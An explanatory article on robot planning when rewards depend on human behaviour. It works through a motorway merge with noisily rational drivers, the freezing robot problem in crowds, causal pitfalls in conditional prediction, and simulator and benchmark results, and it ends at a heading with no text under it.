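# Why a robot's utility depends on the human's policy, and how this changes planning

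## What does it mean for a robot's reward to depend on what a person does?

To plan a robot's movements, an engineer usually defines a numerical score, or reward, for how well things are going and supplies a model of how the world responds to the robot. A computer then searches for the movements that earn the highest total reward. This works well for robots that operate by themselves, such as in a fenced-off factory cell, but it needs changing near people, because their actions also affect the reward. When a car pulls into a gap on a motorway, for example, how well it does depends partly on whether the driver behind it slows down. The field of human-robot interaction studies planning under these conditions, drawing on control theory, reinforcement learning (methods by which machines learn to act from rewards) and game theory (the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on several parties).

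### A robot by itself

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) starts with a robot arm picking up a glass. The arm needs figures for the position and orientation of the glass, the other objects on the table, and how those objects will move if it pushes them aside. The *state*, x, is a full description of the situation at one moment. The *action*, u_R, is what the robot does at that moment, where R stands for robot. These letters come from control theory; reinforcement learning texts such as Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mostly use s and a. A *reward*, r_R, is a number that scores a single step. It might be +10 when the glass is in the gripper, −50 when it is on the floor, and a small negative number for each second. A *policy*, π_R, is a rule that gives the robot's action, or the probability of each action, in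 every state.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is the standard model for a single agent. It specifies the possible states, the actions, the reward, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history. An MDP can include a lot of uncertainty. For example, the glass may be wet and slip one time in twenty, and the arm may do better to move slowly until it senses contact. But the glass and gripper fix that probability, so the planner can average over it.

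The robot aims to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, which Murphy presents as an instance of the principle of maximum expected utility. *Utility* here means the total reward over the whole planning period, R_R, or its expected value when the outcome is uncertain. Textbooks often shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the factor can be 1 when the length of the task is fixed and known, and the formulas below leave it out.

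Robots rarely follow a long plan to its end, because small errors in the model add up. Instead, a robot usually plans a short way ahead, takes the first action, checks where it has ended up, and plans again. Engineers call this *replanning*, or model predictive control. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulated highway where the car's low-level planner looked ahead five steps of a tenth of a second each, then started over. Replanning helps a robot recover from a surprise but not foresee one, so a car that replans ten times a second still needs some idea of what the driver behind it will do in the next half-second.

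### The same objective with a person in it

*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017), roboticist Anca Dragan's summary of her group's work, sets the two versions of the problem side by side. In the paper, the state of the interaction problem consists of the world, the robot and the human. The human has their own actions, u_H, and their own reward, r_H. The two objectives are shown below, where bold letters stand for whole sequences of actions, x⁰ is the starting state, and f is the rule that produces the next state.

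Robot alone: R_R(x⁰, **u_R**) = Σₜ r_R(xᵗ, u_Rᵗ), where xᵗ⁺¹ = f(xᵗ, u_Rᵗ)

Robot and person: R_R(x⁰, **u_R**, **u_H**) = Σₜ r_R(xᵗ, u_Rᵗ, u_Hᵗ), where xᵗ⁺¹ = f(xᵗ, u_Rᵗ, u_Hᵗ)

(Both lines leave out chance events such as the slipping glass, to simplify the comparison.) The second line has one more argument than the first, the person's actions, which the robot cannot set. An objective that depends on the future actions of both robot and human is called a *coupled objective*. The person also has one, R_H, which is the sum of rewards r_H(x, u_R, u_H; θ_H), where the hidden numbers θ_H describe what this particular person wants. The two reward functions may coincide, as they roughly do when a person and a robot carry a table together, but on the road they usually differ.

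The human action u_H appears in two places in the second line, inside f and inside r_R, so a person can affect the robot's reward in two ways. The more common way is through the state. If a driver brakes and opens a gap, the robot is rewarded for being safely in the gap, even though the reward function has no term for braking. Fisac and colleagues put safety in this class because it depends on where both vehicles are. A designer can also score the human's action directly, as in Fisac and colleagues' example of a penalty when the autonomous car causes other vehicles to manoeuvre abruptly. With such a term, two encounters that leave the cars in exactly the same positions can earn different rewards, because in one of them a driver had to brake hard.

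The reward function alone is not enough to tell whether an objective is coupled. A reward that mentions only distances and speeds is coupled if a person's actions help determine them, even though the same reward could be used for a robot on an empty road.

### What changes and what stays fixed

"The robot's reward depends on the person" can suggest that the robot's goals shift about according to who is nearby. The formulas contain nothing like that. The reward function r_R is fixed: put in the same state and the same pair of actions, and the same number comes out, whoever the person is. What varies is the *expected utility* of each plan the robot might adopt. To work that out, the planner has to average over the things the person might do, weighted by their probabilities, and those probabilities are the person's policy, π_H:

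expected utility of a plan **u_R** = E[ R_R(x⁰, **u_R**, **u_H**) ], with **u_H** drawn according to π_H

Nikolaidis and colleagues write the robot's problem in this form, as a search for the policy π_R that maximises expected total reward given both π_R and π_H. If the robot could control both sets of actions, they point out, it would simply compute the best pair. The human, though, is "not another actuator", and the robot can only estimate how the person makes decisions and predict from that. (The person's policy may in turn depend on the robot's, which complicates the averaging.)

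The value of a robot's plan is undefined until someone specifies the human's policy, π_H. Engineers who leave people out of the planner still assume a policy, usually without saying so. For example, they may assume that the person will stand still or keep moving at the same speed.

### A merge, worked through

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, studied a car that can merge in front of a human driver and so get that driver to slow down. A much simpler version, with invented numbers, shows the arithmetic. The car can wait for a later gap or merge now. The driver coming up behind can brake or hold speed. The car's rewards are these:

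| | Driver brakes | Driver holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | 10 | −100 |
| Car waits | 4 | 4 |

Let p be the probability that the driver brakes if the car merges. Merging is then worth 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. Waiting is worth 4 whatever the driver does. Merging is better when 110p − 100 is more than 4, which means p must be above 104/110, or about 94.5%. If the driver brakes nine times out of ten, merging is worth −1, so the car should wait.

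The table never changes from here on. All that remains is to find p, and p is a fact about the driver.

One way to get p is to assume that the driver always chooses the action with the highest reward for them. Suppose an attentive driver gets a reward of −1 for braking, which is a nuisance, and −4 for holding speed, which is frightening or worse. A perfectly rational driver with these rewards brakes every time, so p is 1 and merging is worth the full 10. A distracted driver who has only half noticed the car might have rewards of −1 and −2.5. Braking is still better, so p is again 1 and the car again merges. The assumption removes the difference between the two drivers from the prediction, and the car needs that difference to decide whether to merge.

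Roboticists therefore mostly use a softer assumption, the *noisily rational* model, also known as Boltzmann rationality after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape. A person picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(u_H | x, u_R) = exp(β r_H(x, u_R, u_H)) / Σ exp(β r_H(x, u_R, u′_H))

The denominator sums over every action u′_H open to the person, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For choices over many steps, the person's total R_H replaces r_H, which is the form Dragan uses. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero the choice is completely random, and as β grows towards infinity the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. The calculation here sets β to 1.

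For the attentive driver, exp(−1) is 0.368 and exp(−4) is 0.018. The probability of braking is 0.368 divided by the sum of the two, which comes to 0.953. For the distracted driver exp(−2.5) is 0.082, and the same division gives 0.818. Put each into 110p − 100 (keeping the unrounded probabilities):

| Driver | Reward for braking | Reward for holding speed | Probability of braking | Merging is worth | Waiting is worth | Better choice |
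|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | −1 | −4 | 0.953 | 4.8 | 4 | Merge |
| Distracted | −1 | −2.5 | 0.818 | −10.1 | 4 | Wait |

The car's reward function and position on the road are the same in each case, but its best action differs because the person behind it differs. If the car modeled the distracted driver as perfectly rational, it would calculate a reward of 10 for merging in front of them and do so, when the plan was worth −10.1.

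The attentive driver is only just likely enough to brake for the car to merge. With β at 1, the braking probability passes the required 94.5% when the driver's reward for braking exceeds the reward for holding speed by ln(104/6), about 2.85. The attentive driver's gap is 3, so a small change to the car's own reward can make it wait instead. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 2 points for making another driver brake, which scores the human's action directly. The reward for a successful merge falls to 8, the car needs a braking probability above 96.3%, and it should wait for the attentive driver too. This penalty changes r_R, whereas swapping one driver for the other changes only π_H. Either change can make the car wait instead of merging, so an engineer who sees only the waiting car could easily mistake one for the other.

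### What the driver's "reward" stands for

In this model, r_H is chosen to reproduce a person's behaviour, so it reflects whatever makes one action more likely than another, including how much of the situation the person has noticed. This explains the −2.5, even though a crash is no better for a distracted driver than for an attentive one. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) similarly treats attention level and driving style as underlying parameters of the driver's utility.

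We can also describe the distracted driver by keeping the attentive driver's rewards of −1 and −4 and halving β. Half the gap of 3 is 1.5, the same as the gap between −1 and −2.5, so the probability of braking is again 0.818. The changed rewards describe a driver who minds holding speed less, while the halved β describes one who minds it as much as the attentive driver does but chooses more erratically. Pitis (2026) shows in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that, in general, choices under this formula reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so any claim about the right value of β is meaningless until someone fixes that scale. The ambiguity is harmless for this merge, since both descriptions give the same p. It could matter at the next junction, because a driver with a low β chooses erratically in everything, while a driver with unusual rewards for this one situation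 may be quite predictable elsewhere.

### Why an exponential?

The formula is common in robotics, but it rests on an assumption about choice rather than a law of psychology. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) trace it to the choice axiom of the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which concerns decisions among distinct options. The axiom's central condition, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that how much likelier a person is to choose one option than another should not depend on what other options are available.

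Pitis derives the exponential from that condition by also assuming that only differences in reward matter. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of the probabilities of two actions whose rewards differ by d. For three actions a, b and c, the ratio of a to b multiplied by the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. So ψ(d₁) × ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂), where d₁ is the reward of a minus that of b, and d₂ is the reward of b minus that of c. If actions with higher reward are always more likely, the only functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above zero. Pitis uses the argument to guide how artificial agents ought to choose, whereas Luce wanted to describe how people do choose. The algebra is the same in both cases, but whether people satisfy the condition has to be tested by experiment.

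The argument needs at least three actions, but the driver in the merging example has only two. With two, any rule that makes braking more likely as its advantage grows would meet the condition, so the 0.953 depends on using the exponential formula by convention. That choice makes little difference in this example. In one alternative, the random-utility model, people add a random error to each option's value and pick the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same overall spread as the exponential formula implies, the attentive driver brakes with probability 0.951, merging is worth 4.6, and the car still merges.

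The list of options matters far more. Suppose the engineer splits "hold speed" into two entries, "hold speed" and "hold speed while drifting slightly left", and gives each a reward of −4. The formula now gives probability to two bad options instead of one, so the chance of braking falls to 0.909 and the value of merging drops from 4.8 to roughly zero. The car waits because the engineer's list changed, even though the driver didn't.

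Bobu and colleagues tested whether people behave as the formula implies in such cases. They recruited 80 people online and showed them routes across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between a left-hand and a right-hand route of equal length (plus an obviously bad one, as an attention check), and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same routes plus two close copies of the right-hand one. Under the noisily rational model, the share going left should have fallen to 23%, but it was 41%. People seem to have treated the three similar routes more like one option than three. The researchers' own model, which gives less weight to an option when many others resemble it, predicted 47.5%, and the data were statistically compatible with that.

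Only 37 people were in the group that saw the extra routes, and picking a line on a screen is very different from driving. Still, the result is more relevant to robots than the toy set-up suggests. A driver chooses from a continuous range of pedal pressures, most of them similar to one another, and someone has to divide that range into options such as "brake" and "hold speed" before the formula can be applied. The noisily rational model is a sensible way to turn a person's rewards into probabilities, but when a decision is as finely balanced as this merge, an engineer should check that it stays the same when the range is divided differently.

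### Robinson Crusoe and the participant

Economists met the same difficulty long before there were robots to plan for. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the book that founded game theory. Near its beginning, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* compares two people. One is Robinson Crusoe, who is alone on his island and has to satisfy his wants as well as he can with the goods he has. Like the arm with the wet glass, he faces an ordinary problem of finding a maximum, though it may be long and tiresome to solve. He controls every variable that the result depends on, except for things like the weather, which follow statistical laws, so he can work with averages.

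When someone trades with others, the result depends on the others' actions too, so each participant is trying to maximise a function without controlling all of its variables. Von Neumann and Morgenstern say this is not a maximum problem but "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems". They add that giving Crusoe more variables only makes his calculations longer, while adding a second participant changes the kind of problem he has. The same holds for robots. An arm with seven joints is harder to plan for than an arm with three, but in both cases the planner sets every joint. A person reaching for the same glass as the robot adds variables that the planner does not set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also note that when the participants' interests are roughly parallel, the situation is closer to a simple maximum problem, so planning is less difficult when the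 robot and the person want much the same thing.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern hold that a participant cannot describe other people's variables by statistical assumptions, as Crusoe does with the weather, because those people follow rational principles of their own. They want a method for understanding those principles. The car in the merging example goes some way towards this. It did take an average, using a probability of 0.953 that the driver would brake, which seems to be what they forbid. But it worked out that probability from what the driver stood to gain and lose, rather than from how often cars brake on this stretch of road, and the probability changed when those stakes changed.

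The driver example meets only part of the book's requirement, which also includes an account of how the participants' interests interact. Crusoe's expectations don't affect the weather, but traders each act on what they expect the others to do. The driver in the example only reacts once the car has moved. If the driver could also speed up beforehand to deter the car from merging, p would depend partly on what the driver expected the car to do.

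## Why is it not enough to predict people first and plan around them?

The merging car needed the probability that the driver behind would brake if the car merged. Many robots use something simpler, a forecast of what people will do that is made before the robot has chosen a plan. Typically, sensors find the people and vehicles nearby, and a predictor extends each one's path a few seconds ahead. A planner then looks for a route that avoids those paths, treating the people and vehicles as moving obstacles. The crudest predictor, constant velocity, assumes that everyone keeps the same speed and direction. Other predictors learn from recordings of traffic or pedestrians.

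The planner averages over human actions **u_H** drawn from P(**u_H** | observations so far), but it needs P(**u_H** | observations so far, **u_R**), which also conditions on the robot's planned actions **u_R**. It therefore evaluates every candidate plan against the same prediction of what people will do. This design lets separate teams build and test the predictor and the planner, and it saves a lot of computing because one forecast serves every plan.

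This approach fails when a robot car tries to merge on a motorway. A driver with a clear lane ahead will almost certainly hold speed, so a forecast that leaves out the merge puts the chance of braking near zero. The expected utility of merging is then about −100, so the car waits. Replanning a tenth of a second later doesn't help, because the new forecast also leaves out the merge. In a steady stream of traffic, the car waits until the stream ends, even if most of the drivers would have let it in.

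### The freezing robot

Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the pedestrian version in 2010 and called it the *freezing robot problem*. In a dense enough crowd, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, so the robot stops or makes a long detour, while people keep walking through the same crowd.

Trautman's thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), argues that forecasting each person separately, however precisely, cannot solve the problem of planning a path through a crowd. Many researchers worked on sharper forecasts because uncertainty about people's positions grows quickly. If a predictor knows a walker's speed only to within 0.3 metres per second either way, the band of possible positions is 0.6 metres long after one second and 2.4 metres long after four, and a few such bands cover the floor.

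Write f_R for the robot's path, f₁ to fₙ for the paths of n people, and z for the observations so far. The cost c (utility with the sign reversed) is the length of the robot's path plus penalties for collisions. The planner looks for the f_R that minimises the expected cost:

J(f_R | z) = ∫ c(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) p(f₁, …, fₙ | z) df₁ … dfₙ

If the forecasts are perfect, the distribution p shrinks to one set of paths, f₁* to fₙ*, and the integral disappears, leaving J = c(f_R, f₁*, …, fₙ*). Because everyone's path is fixed, adding another person can close a gap but never open one, so the lowest achievable J stays the same or rises. With enough people, no clear route is left and the robot freezes, even with perfect forecasts. Less certain forecasts would not help, because a planner with less information does no better on average than one with more.

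The problem can arise with only two people. If they walk shoulder to shoulder down the middle of a corridor 2.4 metres wide and take up 1.2 metres, they leave 0.6 metres on each side. A robot that needs 0.9 metres would find no way through, even with a perfect forecast of their straight paths. Yet if the pair shifted 30 centimetres to one side, as most people would without thinking, the robot would fit.

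The "perfect" prediction of straight paths is correct only if the robot keeps away from the pair. If the robot approached, they would move differently, so there is no single true path to forecast until the robot has chosen its own. Prediction is still as useful as ever, provided that the robot's path is one of its inputs.

### One distribution over everybody's paths

A planner can account for the robot's effect on people by predicting their paths given the robot's, p(f₁, …, fₙ | z, f_R). Trautman rejects this approach, arguing that such a model would have everyone give way, making the robot "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. That objection applies only if the model makes people give way. Planners that compute a driver's best response also condition on the robot's plan, but their modeled drivers need not always yield.

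Trautman's alternative treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It begins with a separate forecast for each agent in the form of a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole smooth curves, here paths through time. It then multiplies the forecasts together with an interaction term, ψ:

p(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ | z) = (1/Z) ψ(f_R, f₁, …, fₙ) × p(f_R | z) × p(f₁ | z) × … × p(fₙ | z)

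Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Without ψ, this would be the usual set of independent forecasts. The interaction term is a product with one factor for every pair of agents at every time step, and each factor depends on the distance d between the two:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Trautman set h to the closest distance at which pedestrians pass each other and α between 0.9 and 0.99. With α at 0.99, two agents in the same spot contribute a factor of 0.01, which nearly rules out that combination of paths. At a distance of h the factor is 0.40, and at three times h it is 0.99, so people far apart hardly affect each other. The model is called *interacting Gaussian processes*, or IGP. The robot finds the most probable combination of paths for everyone, including itself, and follows its own path in that combination, replanning as it goes.

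This makes the robot expect cooperation, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a robot and a walker are heading straight at each other and need 0.6 metres of sideways separation, and the forecast for each has a sideways standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the robot does all the moving, the relative probability is exp(−0.6²/(2 × 0.3²)), or 0.135. If each moves 0.3 metres, it is exp(−½) × exp(−½), or 0.368. Sharing the detour is nearly three times as probable, so the robot starts on half a detour and expects the walker to make the other half. If the walker keeps going straight, later observations outweigh that expectation and the robot goes round.

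The even split comes from giving both agents the same spread, which is an assumption about how willing people are to move. Trautman and Patel (2020), in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, call this spread an agent's "flexibility". They argue that tuning a parameter such as h adds a further, hidden assumption about flexibility, and their later model computes the interaction from the individual forecasts alone. Neither version accounts for what the walker gains by moving. The robot's own reward is no longer explicit either, because the formula treats its destination as an observation of where the robot will end up.

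### Lunchtime at Caltech

Trautman tested IGP in a student dining hall at Caltech, where the robot had to cross six metres of floor between the pizza, the buffet and the soda fountain. The robot had a wheeled base and a frame about the size of a human torso, and it moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, and the software modelled the five most likely to collide with the robot. Crowds reached about one person per square metre, which is shoulder to shoulder.

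The study included 488 runs. Six people drove the robot by remote control in 85 of them. A *reactive* planner, which moved the robot in a straight line and only adjusted its speed, controlled it in another 80. This planner could not make progress in crowds averaging more than 0.55 people per square metre. The other 323 runs compared a noncooperative planner, which planned a route around each person's most likely path, with two versions of IGP. The multi-goal version also allowed for uncertainty about which food station each person was heading to.

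Trautman walked close behind the robot and stopped it when it came within a metre of a person or wall and a collision looked imminent. The runs he stopped are the "unsafe" ones. The noncooperative planner happened to face denser crowds, so the last column below, recalculated from the thesis's counts, applies each planner's failure rate at each density to the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds.

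| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Share unsafe | Share unsafe in the same mix of crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 80 | 63.5% | 63.5% |
| IGP | 89 | 25 | 28.1% | 42% |
| Multi-goal IGP | 108 | 21 | 19.4% | 32% |

The thesis reports that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as multi-goal IGP. After adjusting for crowd density, the ratio is about two. This estimate is rough because multi-goal IGP made only five runs in the densest crowds, all of them unsafe. The difference is clearer at moderate densities. In one density range, 12 of 16 noncooperative runs were unsafe, compared with 2 of 13 for multi-goal IGP.

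The most telling comparison is with the basic IGP planner, which gave each person a single goal and so forecast individuals more crudely than the noncooperative planner, but still did better. That supports Trautman's claim that modelling the interaction matters more than refining each forecast. But the study didn't measure how far the diners moved aside. Many of the noncooperative planner's failures happened because the robot, avoiding people, crept along the walls and couldn't steer precisely enough to stay off them, so the difference might have been smaller in a wider room. Trautman also judged the emergency stops himself, and acknowledges that his presence probably affected the crowd.

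### Watching a merge and making one

An obvious way to get forecasts that take account of the robot's plan is to learn them from recordings. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes the task as answering "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" Engineers train a model on recorded traffic to predict the other cars' paths, with one car's actual future path as an extra input. They then replace that path with the robot's plan.

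*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) explains why it can be dangerous for a robot to predict how drivers will respond to its actions using a model trained on recorded driving. The recorded drivers chose their paths in response to the people around them. The model therefore learns from cases where a car merged because another driver made room, but the robot uses it as if the other driver will make room because the robot merges.

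Suppose we have recordings of 100 encounters like the merge (the numbers here are invented). Sixty of the drivers behind would make room for a merging car and 40 wouldn't, but they all look alike at the moment of the forecast. In the next second, small changes in speed show which group most of them belong to. The human drivers who want to merge watch for those changes, and they merge in front of 54 of the 60 who would make room and 2 of the 40 who wouldn't.

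P(driver makes room | car merges) = 54/56 = 96.4%

P(driver makes room | do(car merges)) = 60/100 = 60%

The "do" notation, from the theory of causality, means that somebody imposes the action regardless of what the other driver does. The 96.4% from the recordings is above the 94.5% the car needed in the earlier example, so the car values merging at 6.1 and waiting at 4, and it merges. But a robot that commits to merging regardless meets all 100 drivers, so its plan is worth 110 × 0.6 − 100, or −34.

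The 96.4% success rate is correct for a driver who looks first. A robot that watched for the same signs and followed the same rule would merge 56 times in 100 and earn an average reward of (54 × 10 − 2 × 100 + 44 × 4)/100, or about 5.2, which is better than always waiting. The error is applying that success rate to a plan in which the robot merges without looking first.

Tang and colleagues produced the same error in a simulation of two cars approaching a crossing point, each 15 metres away. The human-driven car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, but the robot planned to accelerate hard and go first. In the conditional forecast, the human always yielded and there were no collisions. When the robot carried out the plan in 10,000 simulated trials, some human-driven cars didn't yield, and those that did began braking later than forecast.

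Engineers can test for this fault. A driver can't respond at one second to something the robot will do at five, so the later part of the robot's plan should not influence the early part of the forecast. Tang and colleagues tested Trajectron++, a leading predictor at the time, on recorded city driving. They divided six seconds of the recording car's future path into three equal parts and measured how much each contributed to the accuracy of the first two seconds of the forecast. On a score based on likelihood, the contributions were 0.064, 0.019 and 0.018, when the last two should have been zero. Blocking one input channel reduced the last two contributions to zero. Knowing the car's future path had improved the likelihood score by 13.4%, but after the repair the improvement was only 4.8%, so an engineer choosing between the models by their scores on recordings would have picked the faulty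 one.

One remedy is to build the forecast step by step. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) runs learned driver policies forward in a simulation and overrides one car's accelerations, so that the others respond only to what has already happened. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) imposes the same condition on branching plans under the name "causal consistency". Getting the order of time right is only a minimum requirement, as Tang and colleagues say. A learned model may still be wrong about how people respond to plans unlike any in its data, and recordings may lack signals, such as a glance, that the original drivers used.

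### Who is driving the other cars in the simulator?

The same problem arises when testing a planner, because someone has to decide what the simulated people do. In *replayed* simulation, they follow their recorded paths whatever the robot does. A recorded driver will hit a car that has merged in front, and will also leave open a gap they originally made for someone else. Replay still suits *DriveMLP* (2026), which trains a driving policy using a reward that compares it with the recorded expert. That comparison would stop making sense if the other cars behaved differently.

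In *reactive* simulation, the other road users respond to the car being tested, and the results depend heavily on how they respond. nuPlan, a widely used driving benchmark built from real recordings, offers reactive traffic that follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration mainly from its speed and the gap to the vehicle ahead. These cars keep to the middle of their lanes and never edge aside. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the ones that mattered most with cars controlled by a model learned from human driving. On a set of hard scenarios, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 points out of 100 to 67.3, while PlanTF, which imitates human drivers, rose from 60.3 to 73.4, so their order reversed although neither planner had changed. The recorded human drivers' own paths scored 68.8 among the formula-driven cars and 85.9 among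 the learned ones. This is good evidence that the formula-driven traffic was unrealistic, though traffic learned from human recordings may also favour planners that imitate humans.

A planner's score can also depend on how aggressively the simulated drivers behave. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), one planner scored 34.9 among aggressive drivers and 21.5 among cautious ones in the same scenarios. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found that training with reactive traffic generally led to fewer collisions than training with replayed traffic, but that the advantage shrank when the car replanned every half-second. Training on an even mixture of the two gave the most robust results.

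Simulated pedestrians can make way for a robot too readily. Trautman and Patel report that one version of IGP had no collisions in a crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs against recorded pedestrians. A planner trained by reinforcement learning also had no collisions in other researchers' simulations and was unsafe in 17% of runs on the recordings. Since recorded pedestrians never step aside for the robot, the true figures for both planners probably lie between these results.

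### When a simple forecast does as well

For years, planners with reactive forecasts did not easily beat those with constant-velocity forecasts, despite the case against predict-then-plan. Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) note in *INTERACT* that the strongest nuPlan planners that reasoned about other road users still assumed constant velocity. On one standard set of scenarios, PDM-Closed, which makes this assumption, scores 92.1, while GameFormer and DTPP, which use learned reactive forecasts, score 79.8 and 66.1. These planners also differ in many other ways, so Distelzweig and colleagues put three kinds of forecast into a single planner of their own. The reactive forecast predicts the other cars step by step while forcing the robot's car along a candidate path, which meets Tang and colleagues' condition about time.

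| Forecast used by the planner | Hard scenarios | Lane changes in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, reacts to the robot's plan | 85.4 | 89.1 |
| Learned, ignores the robot's plan | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Constant velocity | 84.1 | 85.3 |

On the hard scenarios, including the robot's plan in the forecast made no useful difference, and even assuming constant velocity lowered the score by little more than a point. On lane changes, the reactive forecast scored about four points higher, mostly because the car made more progress, as we would expect from the freezing argument. Constant velocity also did slightly better on lane changes than the learned forecast that ignored the plan, so the more sophisticated forecast didn't help without accounting for the plan. However, there were only 30 lane-change scenarios, so a single complete failure would change the average by about three points.

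Cooperative models do less well in crowd experiments. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people build block towers in pairs, in a space 3.5 metres square, while a robot drove between the same tables. They ran the study in Michigan with a slim robot and in Toulouse with one weighing 227 kilograms. In each session the robot used the same planner with five ways of handling people: ignoring them, assuming they would stand still, assuming they would move at constant velocity, predicting their joint movement with a learned model, and using a planner called CoHAN, which assumes that people and robot will cooperate equally.

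Constant velocity had the lowest average error at both sites. Neither cooperative model clearly improved the team's productivity or reduced people's workload, and CoHAN made people more uncomfortable than constant velocity did. Stratton and colleagues also measured who avoided collisions, with a score that is positive when someone steers away from a coming collision and negative when they steer towards one. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.183 and the people 0.024. In Michigan the robot scored 0.032 and the people −0.041, so on average the people weren't avoiding the robot. Assuming an even split of the detour, as in the IGP calculation, would have been badly wrong in Michigan. The dining hall was often far more crowded, which may be why expecting cooperation helped there.

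A forecast's average error may also be a poor guide to its usefulness. In the crowd simulations of *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025), a joint forecast of everyone's movements gave the best navigation even though its error was not consistently the lowest. In Stratton and colleagues' study, the robot that ignored people had higher team productivity than either cooperative model. It could drive straight to its goals while people avoided it, and they moved more smoothly around it than around any of the others. One participant thought this robot, which never reacted to anyone, "seemed more predictable".

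## When can the person be treated as part of the environment?

A Markov decision process works with any fixed table of transition probabilities, whether it describes a wet glass or a driver. The table can therefore include a person who reacts to the robot, if an engineer can write down those reactions before the planner starts comparing policies. Whether the engineer can do this depends on what the person reacts to.

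### Averaging over what the person does

Take a person whose policy is fixed and depends only on the present state, π_H(u_H | x). Let T(x′ | x, u_R, u_H) be the probability that the next state is x′ once both have acted. The robot can't choose u_H, but it can average over it, once for the transitions and once for the reward:

P(x′ | x, u_R) = Σ π_H(u_H | x) T(x′ | x, u_R, u_H)

r(x, u_R) = Σ π_H(u_H | x) r_R(x, u_R, u_H)

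Both sums run over the person's possible actions, so u_H disappears from the left-hand sides. The result is an ordinary MDP with states, robot actions, fixed probabilities and a reward. The averaging loses nothing because the robot's objective, expected total reward, is already an average.

The same sums work if the person reacts to the robot's current action, as long as we replace π_H(u_H | x) with π_H(u_H | x, u_R). The table already has a row for each robot action, and the person can behave differently in each row. The merge example had one row for merging and one for waiting. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) takes the same approach for an AI system that intervenes in a person's decisions. Its planning equation weights each outcome by the probability of the human action given what the AI has just done.

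So a person's reactions alone don't create a two-agent planning problem. At the merge, a single-agent planner with the right rows would be enough.

In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), roboticist Dorsa Sadigh models a driver who works out the best response to the robot's whole planned sequence of actions over a short horizon, and observes that the result is still a special case of an MDP. However, the whole sequence has to count as one action, because the driver's first move depends on the robot's later ones. A robot that replans after the first step may never carry out the sequence that the driver is assumed to have responded to. Sadigh assumes that the horizon is short enough for the driver to extrapolate what the robot will do, which is plausible for a second or so of driving.

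### Memory and hidden differences

People also react to what the robot did earlier. A driver the robot has just cut off may be less willing to make room. The planner can account for this by adding the history of states and robot actions to the state, and the calculations then work as before. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that this history can grow without limit. With 100 states and 5 robot actions, three past steps allow 500³, or 125 million, different histories. Their model assumes the person has a short memory, which keeps the number of histories finite and is probably more realistic.

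Averaging over people gives wrong predictions when their differences persist. Suppose that half of drivers always let a signalling car in and half never do, so the average chance of being let in is 50%. A planner that applies this average to every signal treats each one as an independent coin toss. It therefore calculates a 1 − (½)⁵, or 97%, chance that at least one of five signals to the same driver will work. The true chance is 50%, because a driver who ignores the first signal will ignore the other four.

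The planner therefore has to include the lasting difference, θ_H, in the state alongside x. For each value of θ_H, the robot faces an ordinary MDP, which *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) writes as M(θ). Because the robot can't observe θ_H, and so can't tell which MDP it is in, the problem becomes a *partially observable MDP*, or POMDP. To solve it, the planner replaces θ_H with a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible value, and updates that belief as the person acts. Nikolaidis and colleagues also let the parameters change at random in response to the robot's actions, and the model remains a POMDP as long as the rule for the changes is fixed.

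In the merge example, merging was worth 4.8 in front of the attentive driver and −10.1 in front of the distracted one, while waiting was worth 4. The car should therefore merge at once only if it is at least about 95% sure that the driver is attentive. If the two drivers are equally likely, the car should wait and earn 4. But if it could first find out which driver it had, it would merge half the time and earn 4.4 on average. A POMDP planner includes this gain of 0.4 in the value of an action that would reveal which driver it is.

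### A driver who knows what the robot will do

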